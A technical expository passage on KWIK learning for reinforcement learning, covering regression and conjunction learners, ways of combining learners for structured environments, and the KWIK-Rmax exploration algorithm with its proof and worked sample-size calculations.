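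In linear regression, the agent has to average out the noise in several directions at once. Strehl and Littman developed the first KWIK learner for this problem in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and used it to learn environments with continuous states and actions. It fits the weights by least squares, but returns "I don't know" if it has too little earlier data near the new input or if those data don't suit a least-squares estimate. Its KWIK bound is proportional to d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with a bound of d for the noise-free problem.

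Some of this increase may be due to adversarial inputs. Balsubramani cites a bound proportional to d/ε² for an environment that has to fix all its inputs in advance. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, the earlier bound comes to ten million and this one to one thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. The smaller bound does not apply to an agent whose next input depends on what it has just observed.

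Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, present a learner that needs less computation and storage. It keeps a d × d matrix Q, which starts as the identity matrix and shrinks in the directions where the learner has data. For a new input x, the learner computes the length of the vector Qx. If this is below a threshold α, it returns the regression's prediction. Otherwise it returns "I don't know", observes a noisy outcome and updates Q by

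Q ← Q − (Qx)(Qx)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀQx).

With two features and a threshold of 0.05, the length of Qx for the input [1, 0] is 1/(k + 1) after k observations of that input, so the learner makes its first prediction after 20 observations. For [0, 1] the length is still 1, since the learner has no data in that direction. For [0.6, 0.8], which points partly in each direction, it is about 0.8. The learner returns "I don't know" for both of these inputs.

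The learner can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, for much the same reason that R-max runs out of unknown pairs. The diagonal entries of Q add up to d at the start, and their sum stays positive. If all inputs have length at most 1, each "I don't know" lowers the sum by at least α²/2, so there can be at most 2d/α² of them. In the example this limit is 1,600, but the learner would give only 40 such replies if the only inputs were [1, 0] and [0, 1].

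It is less clear how small α has to be. In the conference version of their paper, Walsh and colleagues claim a KWIK bound that grows only linearly with d, apart from logarithms, which would be an improvement by a factor of about d²/log²d. In their proof sketch, they write the prediction error as a weighted sum of the noise in earlier observations, and then apply an inequality that requires the weights not to depend on that noise. But the weights depend on the inputs, and an adversary, or the agent itself, can choose later inputs after seeing earlier outcomes, which the sketch doesn't address. In the abstract of their refined technical report, they claim an improvement only in computation and storage. It is therefore safer for a designer who needs a guarantee to assume a bound that scales as d³/ε⁴.

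The computational gain is still useful. The work per step is proportional to d² however much data has accumulated, whereas in Strehl and Littman's algorithm it also grows with the number of steps so far.

Walsh and colleagues tested several reward learners on a simulated stock market with three sectors of two stocks each, in 20 runs of 250 steps. Two versions of the new learner found good policies fastest. The older KWIK regression and ordinary regression without deliberate exploration took longer, and a learner that counted each case separately took far longer. Regression with epsilon-greedy exploration did not find the correct model. Walsh and colleagues set the threshold to 1.0, much looser than their theorem requires for useful accuracy, so the experiment supports the method in practice rather than the bound.

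Regression can also estimate probabilities that counting cannot. Suppose an action makes a robot hold either object X or object Y, and the robot was already holding both. It cannot tell which effect occurred, or therefore which count to increase. But the probability of what it saw is the sum of the probabilities of the effects that would look the same. Such sums are linear functions of the unknown probabilities, so a KWIK regression can learn from them.

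The basic learners and their bounds are then:

| Learner | Suitable problem | "I don't know" replies, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Finitely many unrelated inputs, no noise | Number of inputs |
| Enumeration | A short list of possible rules, no noise | Number of rules − 1 |
| Distance to a hidden point | Exact distances in d dimensions | d + 1 |
| Linear regression, exact | Weighted sum of d features, no noise | d |
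| Coin | One unknown probability | ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) |
| Linear regression, noisy | Weighted sum of d features, with noise | Proportional to d³/ε⁴, up to logarithms |

Li and colleagues had no general measure of a hypothesis class that would give its KWIK bound, nor a general way to adapt a noise-free learner to noise. For example, they knew of no bound for the hidden-point problem when the distances are noisy. A designer therefore has to find a learner that fits the problem or build one from simpler learners, as the next section describes.

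### Rules that are easy to guess but hard to know

For some classes, the KWIK bound is exponentially larger than the mistake bound. Li and colleagues' example is the conjunction, a rule that is true only if several conditions all hold. A machine with n switches might start only if certain switches are on and certain others are off, while the rest make no difference. The learner sees the position of every switch and has to predict whether the machine will start.

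A mistake-bound learner can begin by always predicting that the machine won't start. Its first mistake comes when the machine does start, which reveals a setting that works. The learner then lists the positions of all n switches in that setting as possible requirements, and predicts a start only when every requirement on the list holds. If the machine starts when some of them don't hold, the learner removes those from the list. Each such mistake removes at least one possible requirement, so there can be at most n more mistakes, or n + 1 in all. The learner never wrongly predicts a start, because it never removes a true requirement.

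A KWIK learner is not allowed to guess "no" while "yes" is still possible, and it learns very little from settings that fail. Suppose that no switch has to be off, and that the n switches are grouped into n/2 pairs. The environment presents only the 2^(n/2) settings in which exactly one switch of each pair is on. For any one of these settings, the machine might need exactly the switches that are on, and so start in that setting and no other in the group. It might also need all n switches on, and so start in none of them. If the environment goes through the settings one by one and the machine never starts, both possibilities remain open each time a new setting comes up, so the learner has to return "I don't know" for all 2^(n/2) settings.

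With 20 switches, this is 1,024 replies compared with at most 21 mistakes, and with 40, it is more than a million compared with at most 41. Balsubramani describes an even wider gap. If exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs has a positive label, a learner that always predicts "negative" makes one mistake, while a KWIK learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 "I don't know" replies.

The larger number is the one that matters for an agent that has to find a working setting by itself. The mistake-bound learner is right nearly all the time because it predicts that nothing will work, and an agent that acted on that prediction would never try the switches. If only one setting in a million starts the machine, the agent faces a long search whichever learner it uses. A teacher can make that search unnecessary by showing the agent settings that work, and a later section describes such demonstrations.

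A learner can also say "I don't know" less often if it is allowed a few mistakes. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places this compromise between ordinary online learning, which allows no abstentions, and KWIK, which allows no mistakes. Balsubramani explains a version of enumeration, due to Sayedi and colleagues, that makes at most k mistakes and says "I don't know" at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

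With a million hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner follows the majority whenever no more than 1,000 hypotheses disagree with it. If the majority is wrong, at most 1,000 hypotheses remain, and ordinary enumeration needs at most 999 more "I don't know" replies to find the right one. When more than 1,000 disagree, the learner returns "I don't know", and the answer it receives eliminates more than 1,000 hypotheses, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times. The learner therefore says "I don't know" fewer than 2,000 times in total, compared with up to 999,999 for strict enumeration. With two permitted mistakes, the bound falls to 300.

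The method requires the learner to see the correct answer after every prediction, but an agent doesn't see the answer for actions it avoids. The designer also can't choose which prediction will be the wrong one. In the two-door example, it could be the one about the right door.

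## Combining learners for structured environments

The learners described so far each solve one small problem, such as estimating a single probability or a single linear function. A model of an environment may need thousands of such estimates. Li and colleagues give rules for combining KWIK learners into a larger KWIK learner whose bound follows from the bounds of its parts. A designer who knows the environment's structure can therefore work out a limit on how often the model will return "I don't know".

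### Splitting up inputs and outputs

Input partition divides the possible inputs into k groups and gives each group its own learner. The combined learner passes each input to the learner for its group and returns that learner's reply. Only one learner handles each input, so the numbers of "I don't know" replies add up:

B(ε, δ) = B₁(ε, δ/k) + … + B_k(ε, δ/k).

Each of the k learners gets a failure probability of δ/k because one wrong prediction by any of them makes the whole run fail. Dividing δ by k increases the number of samples only slightly, since δ appears only inside a logarithm. A coin learner with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 needs 185 tosses on its own and 439 as one of 160 learners.

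Output combination, or the cross-product algorithm, is for predictions with several parts, such as a robot's position and its battery level. A separate learner predicts each part, and the combined learner returns "I don't know" if any of them does. Every such reply comes from at least one learner that still lacks data, so the bound is again the sum of the individual learners' bounds. The actual number of "I don't know" replies is often lower, because one observation can update several learners at once.

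Input partition is enough to build a finite MDP. Take n states and m actions (m is no longer the visit threshold here). Each state-action pair gets a die learner, whose bound grows as (n/ε²) ln(n/δ). There are nm pairs, and each learner's failure probability is δ/(nm), so the total grows as

nm × (n/ε²) × ln(n × nm/δ).

The logarithm is at most twice ln(nm/δ), so the KWIK bound is O(n²m/ε² · ln(nm/δ)). This is essentially the same visit counting as in R-max, because each "I don't know" is one visit to an unknown state-action pair. If the rewards are also unknown, the designer can use output combination to add a reward learner for each pair.

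### Removing wrong candidates

Sometimes the designer has several kinds of rule in mind and doesn't know which is right. The union algorithm is a form of enumeration with a learner for each kind of rule. It predicts only if all the remaining learners agree. Otherwise, it removes the learners that the observed answer contradicts.

Suppose the output is either the distance from a hidden point on a line or a linear function of the input. The first two observations are 2 → 2 and 8 → 4. From these, the distance learner places the hidden point at 4, and the linear learner fits the function x/3 + 4/3. They predict 3 and 5/3 for the input 1, so the union algorithm returns "I don't know" once more. The correct output is 3, so the algorithm removes the linear learner.

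With k learners, the total number of "I don't know" replies is at most (B₁ + … + B_k) + (k − 1). The first term covers replies given because a learner lacks data, and the second covers disagreements, each of which removes at least one learner. (Li and colleagues' 2008 formula has 1 − k in place of k − 1, but their argument gives k − 1.) The rule also needs the wrong learners to stop returning "I don't know" eventually, so Li and colleagues require each learner's limit on these replies to hold even when the true function is outside its class and its accuracy guarantee no longer applies.

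With noisy observations, a single outcome can't show which learner is wrong. Suppose a robot opens a door with probability 0.9 if the handle is dry and 0.1 if it is wet. One learner predicts the outcome from the handle, the other from whether the light is on. Dry and wet handles have been equally common in the second learner's data, so it always predicts 0.5. If the handle is dry and the robot fails, the squared error is 0.81 for the correct learner and 0.25 for the wrong one.

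But such failures happen only one time in ten. The correct candidate's average squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while the wrong candidate's is always 0.25. After 150 attempts the expected totals are 13.5 and 37.5, and the probability that the correct candidate has the larger total is below 5 per cent. Absolute errors would not work here, because with a dry handle a candidate that always predicts success has an average absolute error of 0.1, lower than the correct candidate's 0.18.

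The noisy union algorithm uses this comparison. For two candidates it works as follows:

1. Run both learners at accuracy ε/4, each with failure probability δ/3.
2. If either returns "I don't know", return "I don't know" and give that learner the observation.
3. If the two predictions differ by at most ε, return their midpoint. The correct candidate is within ε/4 of the truth and the midpoint is within ε/2 of the correct candidate, so the error is at most 3ε/4.
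4. If they differ by more than ε, return "I don't know" and add each prediction's squared error to that candidate's total.
5. After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) such disagreements, remove the candidate with the larger total.

The number in step 5 comes from a Hoeffding-type bound. If the predictions differ by Δ, the wrong candidate's expected squared error is higher by at least Δ²/2. The probability that the correct candidate has the larger total squared error after N disagreements is then at most exp(−ε²N/8), and setting this bound equal to δ/3 gives N. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,276. The argument also holds when an agent's later inputs depend on earlier outcomes, because both candidates make their predictions before each outcome is known.

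With k candidates, the algorithm makes this comparison for every pair. Whenever two predictions are too far apart for the algorithm to return an answer, at least one must be far from the correct candidate's prediction, and this adds to the evidence against the candidate that made it. The total bound is therefore the sum of the candidates' own bounds, at a somewhat tighter accuracy than ε, plus a term proportional to (k/ε²) ln(k/δ).

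### Environments made of separate variables

In a factored environment, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on the action and on only a few of the current variables, called its parents. For example, a delivery robot's next battery level might depend on its current level and on whether the robot is at the charger, but not on what it is carrying.

If the designer knows each variable's parents, three layers are enough. Coin learners estimate the individual probabilities. Input partition gives each variable one coin learner for every combination of action and parent values, and output combination joins the predictions for the variables into a prediction of the next state.

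With 10 binary variables, 4 actions and 2 parents per variable, each variable has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of parent values and action. Each combination has two possible outcomes, so the structured model needs 10 × 16 × 2 = 320 table entries. The unstructured model has 1,024 states and needs 1,024 × 4 × 1,024 = 4,194,304 entries.

The saving in experience is smaller than this at first, because the errors of the ten variables add up. To misplace at most 10 per cent of the probability in total, the agent has to know each variable's probability to within 0.01. The probabilities of the two outcomes for each combination add up to 1, so the agent has 160 probabilities to learn. With δ = 0.05, learning them takes about 7 million "I don't know" replies in the worst case, compared with about 148 million for the unstructured model by the formula from Strehl and colleagues. With 20 variables, the structured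 model takes about 61 million and the unstructured model about 150 trillion.

If the designer doesn't know the parents, the model needs a stack of four learners. From the bottom up, these are:

- coin learners for the individual probabilities;
- input partition over actions and parent values;
- noisy union over the possible sets of parents;
- output combination over the variables.

With 10 variables, each has 45 possible pairs of parents and therefore 45 candidate tables. In the worst case this multiplies the number of "I don't know" replies by 45, and the tighter accuracy requirement multiplies it by a further constant, though in practice one observation can update many of the candidates. Putting the noisy union at the top instead would mean choosing between 45¹⁰ complete structures, or about 34 quadrillion.

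### Continuous states and terrain

A robot's position is a point in a continuous space, so the agent may never visit the same state twice. One remedy, used in Strehl and Littman's model, is to assume that each coordinate of the next state is a linear function of d features of the current state and action. Output combination then joins one noisy regression learner per coordinate, and with N coordinates the bound grows as N·d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The model learns quickly because data from any state improve its predictions in every other state, but it can't represent a robot that moves differently on sand and on carpet.

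*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Relocatable Action Models* (Leffler, Littman and Edmunds, 2007) assigns each state a type and assumes that an action has the same outcomes in every state of a given type. It expresses outcomes relative to the current state, for example as "one cell north", so if sand is a type, what the agent learns on one patch of sand applies to all sand.

Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues (2009), in *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, extend this to continuous states. In their algorithm, CORL, the next state is

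s′ = s + β + noise,

where the offset β and the spread of the Gaussian noise depend only on the terrain type and the action. The agent estimates β as the average displacement over its tries and marks a type-action combination as known after a fixed number of them. For a robot that moves in a plane with 3 terrain types and 4 actions, there are 12 combinations with 5 parameters each, or 60 numbers. A grid of 100 by 100 cells would have 40,000 state-action pairs.

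The number of steps on which CORL acts badly is polynomial in the number of dimensions. Planning may still take exponential time, because some of the planners it can use divide the space into a grid. Unlike Strehl and Littman, Brunskill and colleagues let the agent learn the amount of noise, which they argue may be the main difference between two terrains. One of their tests gives the agent a hard deadline, so it has to know how much a route's travel time varies as well as the average.

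Brunskill and colleagues also tested CORL on a standard navigation task, a simulated drive to work based on recorded car trajectories, and a small robot car that had to learn to cross varying terrain. They report that the offset model, though simple, captured the movements of both the cars and the robot well enough for the agent to learn a good strategy quickly. CORL is given the map of terrain types, so the robot test does not show that an agent could work out the types itself.

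### Environments that change from one episode to the next

The environment may also differ between episodes in ways the agent can partly observe beforehand. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, use the example of treating patients. Each patient responds differently, and measurements at the start of treatment partly predict how. There would be too little data to learn a separate model for each patient, and a single model for all of them would ignore their differences.

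Their first algorithm, Cover-Rmax, assumes only that similar measurements mean similar responses. It divides the space of measurements into small balls and keeps separate visit counts for each, which is a form of input partition. With a horizon of 10, an accuracy of 0.1 (as a share of the highest possible value) and probabilities that change at most one for one with the measurements, the balls must have a radius of 0.00125. If each measurement lies between 0 and 1, covering the space takes on the order of 800 balls for one measurement, 640,000 for two and 512 million for three. Modi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth if it can assume only smoothness.

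A stronger assumption removes it. Suppose there are d unknown basic patterns of response, and each patient is a mixture of them with known weights, such as 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. Every transition probability is then a linear function of the weights, so a KWIK regression can learn it from all patients at once. For each state-action pair, the bound on the number of "I don't know" replies is polynomial but steep, growing with d⁴ or d²S², whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors.

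### Choosing a structure

Each of these savings depends on something that the designer tells the learner in advance.

| Structure | What the designer supplies | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | States and actions | Outcomes depend on something the state leaves out |
| Factored, known parents | The parents of each variable | A parent is missing, or variables change together |
| Factored, unknown parents | The maximum number of parents | A variable has more parents, or variables change together |
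| Terrain types | A map of the types | One type covers two kinds of ground |
| Linear dynamics | The features | The next state is not linear in them |
| Mixture of patterns | The weights for each episode | Responses are not mixtures with those weights |

If the assumed structure is too loose, the agent needs more experience to learn. In the ten-variable example, allowing three parents instead of two raises the number of candidate parent sets per variable from 45 to 120 and doubles the size of each table, so the agent has about five times as many probabilities to learn.

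A structure that is too strict is more dangerous than one that is too loose, because the learner stops returning "I don't know" while its predictions are still wrong. Suppose a robot moves 1 metre per step on carpet and 0.6 on gravel, but its map shows a single terrain. After equal experience on both surfaces, the model predicts 0.8 metres everywhere. Over ten steps it is wrong by 2 metres on either surface, and more data in the same mix won't change the estimate.

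A combined model can also be wrong even when each learner is correct. Suppose a glass falls over half the time, and its contents spill exactly when it falls. Two coin learners correctly estimate both probabilities as 0.5. Output combination treats the two events as independent, so the model assigns half of its probability to outcomes that never happen, a quarter to a spill without a fall and a quarter to a fall without a spill.

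A designer who is unsure which structure fits the environment can use noisy union to keep several as candidates. The combined learner returns "I don't know" whenever any remaining candidate does, so including the full table makes the worst-case bound on these responses at least as large as for learning the table alone. A few structures of moderate size are a more sensible choice.

Without noise, the observations may eventually rule out every candidate in the union algorithm, which shows that all of them are wrong. Noisy union only compares candidates with each other, so it always keeps one, however poor. The designer can test the remaining candidate by splitting the data on a feature the model doesn't use. In the door example, the model based on the light predicts 0.5 throughout, but splitting the attempts by whether the handle was wet gives success rates of 0.1 and 0.9. This test can only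 find errors in situations that the agent has already tried.

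## Turning the learner into an exploring agent with KWIK-Rmax

These KWIK learners return a prediction or "I don't know" for a state-action pair, but they don't choose actions. Li and colleagues later added action selection with KWIK-Rmax, an algorithm that keeps the optimism of R-max and replaces its visit counts with whatever KWIK learner suits the environment. The learner's KWIK bound then limits how much the agent explores.

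### The algorithm, line by line

KWIK-Rmax takes as input the states, the actions, the discount factor and two KWIK learners. The transition learner predicts the next-state distribution for a state-action pair with accuracy ε_T and failure probability δ_T. The reward learner predicts the pair's expected reward with accuracy ε_R and failure probability δ_R. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

1. Start both learners without data.
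2. At each time step, query both learners about every state-action pair (s,a).
3. If both return a prediction for a pair, copy the two predictions into the model.
4. If either returns "I don't know", make the pair a self-loop in the model: the action leaves the agent in s with certainty and gives a reward of 1.
5. Compute a near-optimal policy for this model.
6. Take that policy's action in the current state, and observe the reward and the next state.
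7. If the transition learner had returned "I don't know" for this pair, give it the next state. If the reward learner had, give it the reward.
8. Go back to step 2.

A self-loop with reward 1 has value 1/(1 − γ), the same value R-max gives to a state-action pair with too few visits. With a separate die learner for every pair, KWIK-Rmax is essentially R-max.

With other learners, a single observation can make thousands of pairs known. Suppose a robot moves on a 100-by-100 grid with three mapped terrain types and four actions, and the learner needs 100 observations of each action on each type. After the hundredth step north on gravel, the self-loop for "north" disappears from every gravel cell on the map, including cells the robot has never visited. The learner returns "I don't know" for at most 1,200 of the robot's actions. On the same grid, R-max with m = 100 could visit unknown pairs four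 million times.

In step 2 the agent also queries the learners about pairs it isn't about to take, and it gets no observations for those. These queries leave the learner's data unchanged, so the replies don't count towards the KWIK bound, but the accuracy guarantee still covers them. If the learner would make a wrong prediction for any pair, an adversary could present that pair next and make the run fail. The KWIK guarantee holds against such an adversary, so the probability that the model ever contains a wrong transition prediction is at most δ_T.

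### The theorem

Li and colleagues' theorem sets the parameters as follows:

- transition accuracy ε_T = ε(1 − γ)²/16, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions;
- reward accuracy ε_R = ε(1 − γ)/16;
- failure probabilities δ_T = δ_R = δ/4.

Write B_T and B_R for the two learners' KWIK bounds at these settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of time steps on which the agent's strategy is more than ε below optimal is then at most proportional to

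(B_T + B_R + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − γ)²) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

If both KWIK bounds are polynomial in the size of the problem, KWIK-Rmax is PAC-MDP. This is the theorem's only requirement for the learners, so a designer who has found a KWIK learner for an environment doesn't need a new proof that the agent explores efficiently.

### Why it works

The proof compares the agent's model with an imaginary environment that behaves exactly like the real one on known pairs and has the model's self-loops on unknown pairs. The two differ only by the learners' errors. A reward error of ε_R at every step changes a policy's value by at most ε_R/(1 − γ), which is ε/16. A transition error of ε_T changes future value by at most ε_T/(1 − γ) at each step, and by at most ε_T/(1 − γ)² over the whole run, which is also ε/16. Every policy's value in the model is therefore within ε/8 of its value in the imaginary environment.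 This is the discounted form of the simulation lemma's argument.

As in R-max, optimism about unknown pairs makes the best policy in the imaginary environment worth at least V*(s). The best plan in the model is therefore worth at least V*(s) − ε/8 there, though its value in the model may be far above V*(s).

The planner need not find the very best plan. Suppose its plan is within ε/4 of the best in the model. The plan is then worth at least V*(s) − 3ε/8 in the model, and at least V*(s) − ε/2 in the imaginary environment. With τ again the number of steps before the agent next takes an unknown pair, the comparison used for R-max gives

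real value ≥ V*(s) − ε/2 − E[γ^τ]/(1 − γ).

If the plan never leads to an unknown pair, the last term is zero and the agent is within ε/2 of optimal. If the agent is more than ε below optimal, the last term must exceed ε/2, so E[γ^τ] must exceed ε(1 − γ)/2. If we read γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, then with ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, such an agent has at least a one-in-twenty chance of reaching an unknown pair before the process ends.

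Each time the agent takes an unknown pair, at least one learner has returned "I don't know" and receives an observation. This can happen at most B = B_T + B_R times. As in the argument for R-max, each such visit adds at most 1/(1 − γ) to the sum of these chances over all time steps. The average number of bad steps is therefore at most

B/(1 − γ) ÷ ε(1 − γ)/2 = 2B / (ε(1 − γ)²).

To get a bound that holds with high probability, we divide the agent's run into blocks, each starting at a bad step. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, a block of 36 steps gives the agent at least a one-in-forty chance of taking an unknown pair. Over many more than 40 × B blocks, the agent would almost certainly take more than B unknown pairs, which is impossible. The block length accounts for the last logarithm in the theorem. The two learners can each fail with probability δ/4, which leaves δ/2 for an unlucky series of blocks.

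This argument does not require known pairs to stay known. A union of several learners may at first predict an outcome for a pair and later return "I don't know" for the same pair, because new data have made the candidates' predictions diverge. The proof counts the "I don't know" replies that lead to an observation, regardless of which pairs they are for.

### What different learners cost

For a finite MDP with S states and A actions, B_T grows as S²A/ε_T², ignoring logarithms. Since ε_T is proportional to ε(1 − γ)², B_T grows as S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). Multiplying by the theorem's factor of 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) gives S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), the classical rate for R-max. The reward learner adds only a lower-order term. The same substitution works for other learners and shows how strongly the result depends on the accuracy a learner has to reach.

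| Transition learner | KWIK bound | Bad steps, at most | If ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, deterministic outcomes | SA | SA / (ε(1 − γ)²) | × 2 |
| A die for each pair | S²A / ε_T² | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | × 8 |
| Noisy regression, N coordinates and d features | Nd³ / ε_T⁴ | Nd³ / (ε⁵(1 − γ)¹⁰) | × 32 |

The regression row assumes that the noise level is known and that the accuracy needed for each coordinate is proportional to ε_T. Regression is used because its bound does not depend on S, but that bound grows much faster as ε shrinks and γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the regression bound by 1,024 and the dice bound by 64.

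### The constants, worked through

With ε = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the highest possible value is 10, so the agent may fall short of optimal by a tenth of that, and the theorem's guarantee may fail in one run in five. These lenient requirements give ε_T = 0.01/16 = 0.000625, ε_R = 0.1/16 = 0.00625 and a failure probability of 0.05 for each learner.

Now consider one state-action pair with two possible next states. If the estimate of one probability is too high by some amount, the other is too low by the same amount, so the absolute differences add up to twice the error. The learner must therefore estimate the probability to within 0.0003125. By Hoeffding's inequality this takes

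ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.0003125²) ≈ 18.9 million observations.

The average of a noisy reward needs about 47,000.

An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has 80 state-action pairs. If each pair has two possible next states, and the learners for the 80 pairs share the failure probability of 0.05, each pair needs 41 million observations, or 3.3 billion in all. The bound on the average number of bad steps is 200 times that, about 660 billion. An agent making ten decisions a second would take about 2,000 years to make that many.

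Longer horizons make the numbers worse even if the permitted shortfall stays at a tenth of the highest possible value.

| γ | Highest possible value | ε | Observations for one two-outcome transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 19 million |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 | 76 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 1.9 billion |

Other proofs in this family give thresholds of similar size. Modi and colleagues, whose agent treats a sequence of patients, mark a pair as known after

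m = 128(S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ))H²/ε²

visits, where ε is a share of the highest possible value. With 20 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 27 million. Part of the reason is that their proof reserves half of the permitted model error for differences between similar patients. With identical patients the same argument needs a quarter as many visits, about 7 million. They write that they made no explicit attempt to get the tightest possible result.

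Much of the 19 million comes from loose bounds in the proof. Suppose the two-outcome transition is the only thing the agent doesn't know. An error of e in its probability can change a policy's value by at most 0.9 × e × 10/(1 − 0.9), or 90e. Planning with the wrong value loses at most twice the evaluation error, so an e of about 0.0056 keeps the loss to 1. That takes about 60,000 observations, roughly 300 times fewer. Even this is a worst case, in which the agent takes the uncertain action at every step, one outcome is worth 10 more than the other, and the true probability is near one half, where averages are noisiest.

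The theorem is therefore a poor way to choose ε_T, but a good guide to how the effort grows and which structure is worth building in. In the experiments described earlier, the thresholds came from trial runs or were far looser than the theory requires. The designer can also start from the number of exploratory visits available. If 8,000 visits are divided evenly among the 80 pairs, each pair gets 100, and the standard error of each estimated probability is at most 0.05. The designer can then double the number of visits in a simulator and check whether the final policy improves.

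With such a setting, "known" no longer has the meaning it has in the theorem. If all 80 true probabilities are 0.5, about three of the estimates will be wrong by more than 0.1 after 100 visits, and the agent will treat them as known. This may do no harm if the agent's only goal is a high return. It matters more if a designer relies on "I don't know" as a warning, because the learner gives none for those three pairs.

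### Why a PAC or mistake-bound learner is not enough

Ordinary learners don't work in the same loop in general, though it would be convenient if they did, since there are far more PAC and mistake-bound learners than KWIK learners. Li and colleagues explain why with an environment of flipped and shifted bits. In a version of it, the state is a string of 20 bits. One action flips the first bit, and the other shifts the string by one place, moving the first bit to the end. The agent knows these rules and can reach any of the 1,048,576 strings in at most 40 steps. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it acts in one particular string, which it doesn't know, and 0 in all others.

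As with the single positive input described earlier, a mistake-bound learner that starts by predicting 0 everywhere makes at most one mistake. The rule "always 0" is also excellent by PAC standards, since it is wrong on only one in a million randomly chosen strings. But an agent that plans with either prediction assigns every action a value of 0. If it starts at twenty zeros and breaks ties in favour of shifting, it stays there forever. Its predictions are never wrong, and both guarantees hold. With γ = 0.99, the best policy goes to the rewarding string and then flips one bit back and forth, which is worth at least 33.

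Using these learners more cleverly would not help, because all unvisited strings look alike until the agent finds the rewarding one. Any agent therefore needs to visit about half a million strings on average. The number of steps is exponential in the number of bits, even though the reward function is about as easy to learn as possible in the PAC and mistake-bound senses. So no general theorem can turn an efficient PAC or mistake-bound learner into an efficient explorer. The KWIK bound for this reward function is more than a million, which correctly reflects the difficulty.

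Now suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, with unknown weights. A KWIK learner for exact linear functions needs at most 21 observations to predict the rewards of all 1,048,576 strings. KWIK-Rmax keeps visiting strings whose rewards earlier observations don't determine, as long as doing so looks worthwhile, and it makes at most 21 such visits. A mistake-bound learner that starts with all weights at zero may still leave its agent at the string of twenty zeros, where the observed reward of 0 matches the learner's prediction.

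A small KWIK bound is sufficient for efficient exploration but not always necessary, because a particular environment may never produce the difficult inputs that the bound allows for. For example, if the start string is the rewarding one, the agent discovers this at once and does not need to learn about the other strings.

### Planning, and when to plan again

The theorem counts only the agent's steps in the environment, not the computation between them. Small environments need little of this computation. With 20 states and 4 actions, one round of dynamic programming takes 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600 multiplications. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it takes 63 rounds, or about 100,000 multiplications, to bring the plan within the ε/4 error that the proof allows.

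Structured environments are harder to plan in than to learn. An environment with 20 binary variables may have only a few hundred probabilities to learn, but it has more than a million states, and one round of dynamic programming over the full table would take about 4 trillion multiplications. Step 2 of the algorithm alone goes through every state-action pair, which is impossible if the states are continuous.

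Some planners avoid the full table by looking ahead from the current state only. They use the model to sample a few outcomes of each action, then do the same from each sampled outcome, and repeat this to a fixed depth. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With 4 actions, 5 samples of each and a depth of 10, the search tree has about 10 trillion leaves. A shallow search is feasible but can end exploration too early. If the nearest unknown pair is 15 steps away and the planner looks 10 steps ahead, the search doesn't reach that pair, and the agent chooses its actions using only the rewards within 10 steps.

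As written, KWIK-Rmax plans at every step, but the agent can keep its plan until a learner receives an observation, because the model can't change before then. Coin and die learners change their output only when they have collected enough data, so with 80 pairs the agent replans at most 80 times. A regression learner may change many predictions slightly after each observation.

Even then the agent can wait to replan. The old predictions are still accurate with high probability, and the old self-loops are still optimistic. The only risk is that the agent travels to a pair that the plan treats as unknown but the learner can now predict. The agent can check for this on arrival and replan before acting. Each wasted trip requires at least one new observation since the previous plan, so waiting at most doubles the bound on bad steps.

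The agent that treats patients has to plan more often, because each new patient has different dynamics. Modi and colleagues have it query the learner about every state-action pair at the start of an episode and compute one policy for that episode. In a state where some action is unknown, the agent takes an unknown action instead of following the policy. The exploration loop uses the learner only through three functions, which initialize it, request a prediction and supply an observation. A designer can therefore replace visit counts with another learner without changing the rest of the program.

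### Learning values instead of a model

If planning is too expensive and the task has a fixed number of steps H, an agent can use KWIK learners to predict values directly. Li and Littman (2010) introduced this approach in *Reducing Reinforcement Learning to KWIK Online Regression*. It needs one regression learner for each stage of the episode. The learner for stage h predicts the total reward from that stage to the end if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. In outline:

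1. At each stage, query that stage's learner about every action in the current state.
2. If it returns "I don't know" for some action, take that action. Otherwise take the action with the highest predicted value.
3. When the episode ends, find the last stage at which the agent took an unknown action.
4. Give that stage's learner the reward received there plus the highest predicted value in the next state. If it was the final stage, give it the reward alone.

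Step 4 is always possible because every later stage had predictions for all its actions. Each episode with an unknown action therefore gives one learner an observation. If H is 10 and each learner's KWIK bound is 100, at most 1,000 episodes contain an unknown action. The final stage usually becomes known before the earlier ones because its learner needs only rewards. As in KWIK-Rmax, an agent whose strategy is far from optimal must have a reasonable chance of meeting an unknown action, which limits the number of bad episodes.

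The agent does no planning and compares only a few predictions at each step, but errors build up because each stage learns from the next stage's predictions. If the learners average their observations and each adds an error of at most 0.05, the last stage's values are within 0.05 of the truth and the first stage's are within 0.5. By choosing the action that looks best, the agent can lose twice the stage's error at each stage, or 5.5 out of a possible 10 over the whole episode. To keep the total loss below 1, each learner can add an error of at most about 0.009.

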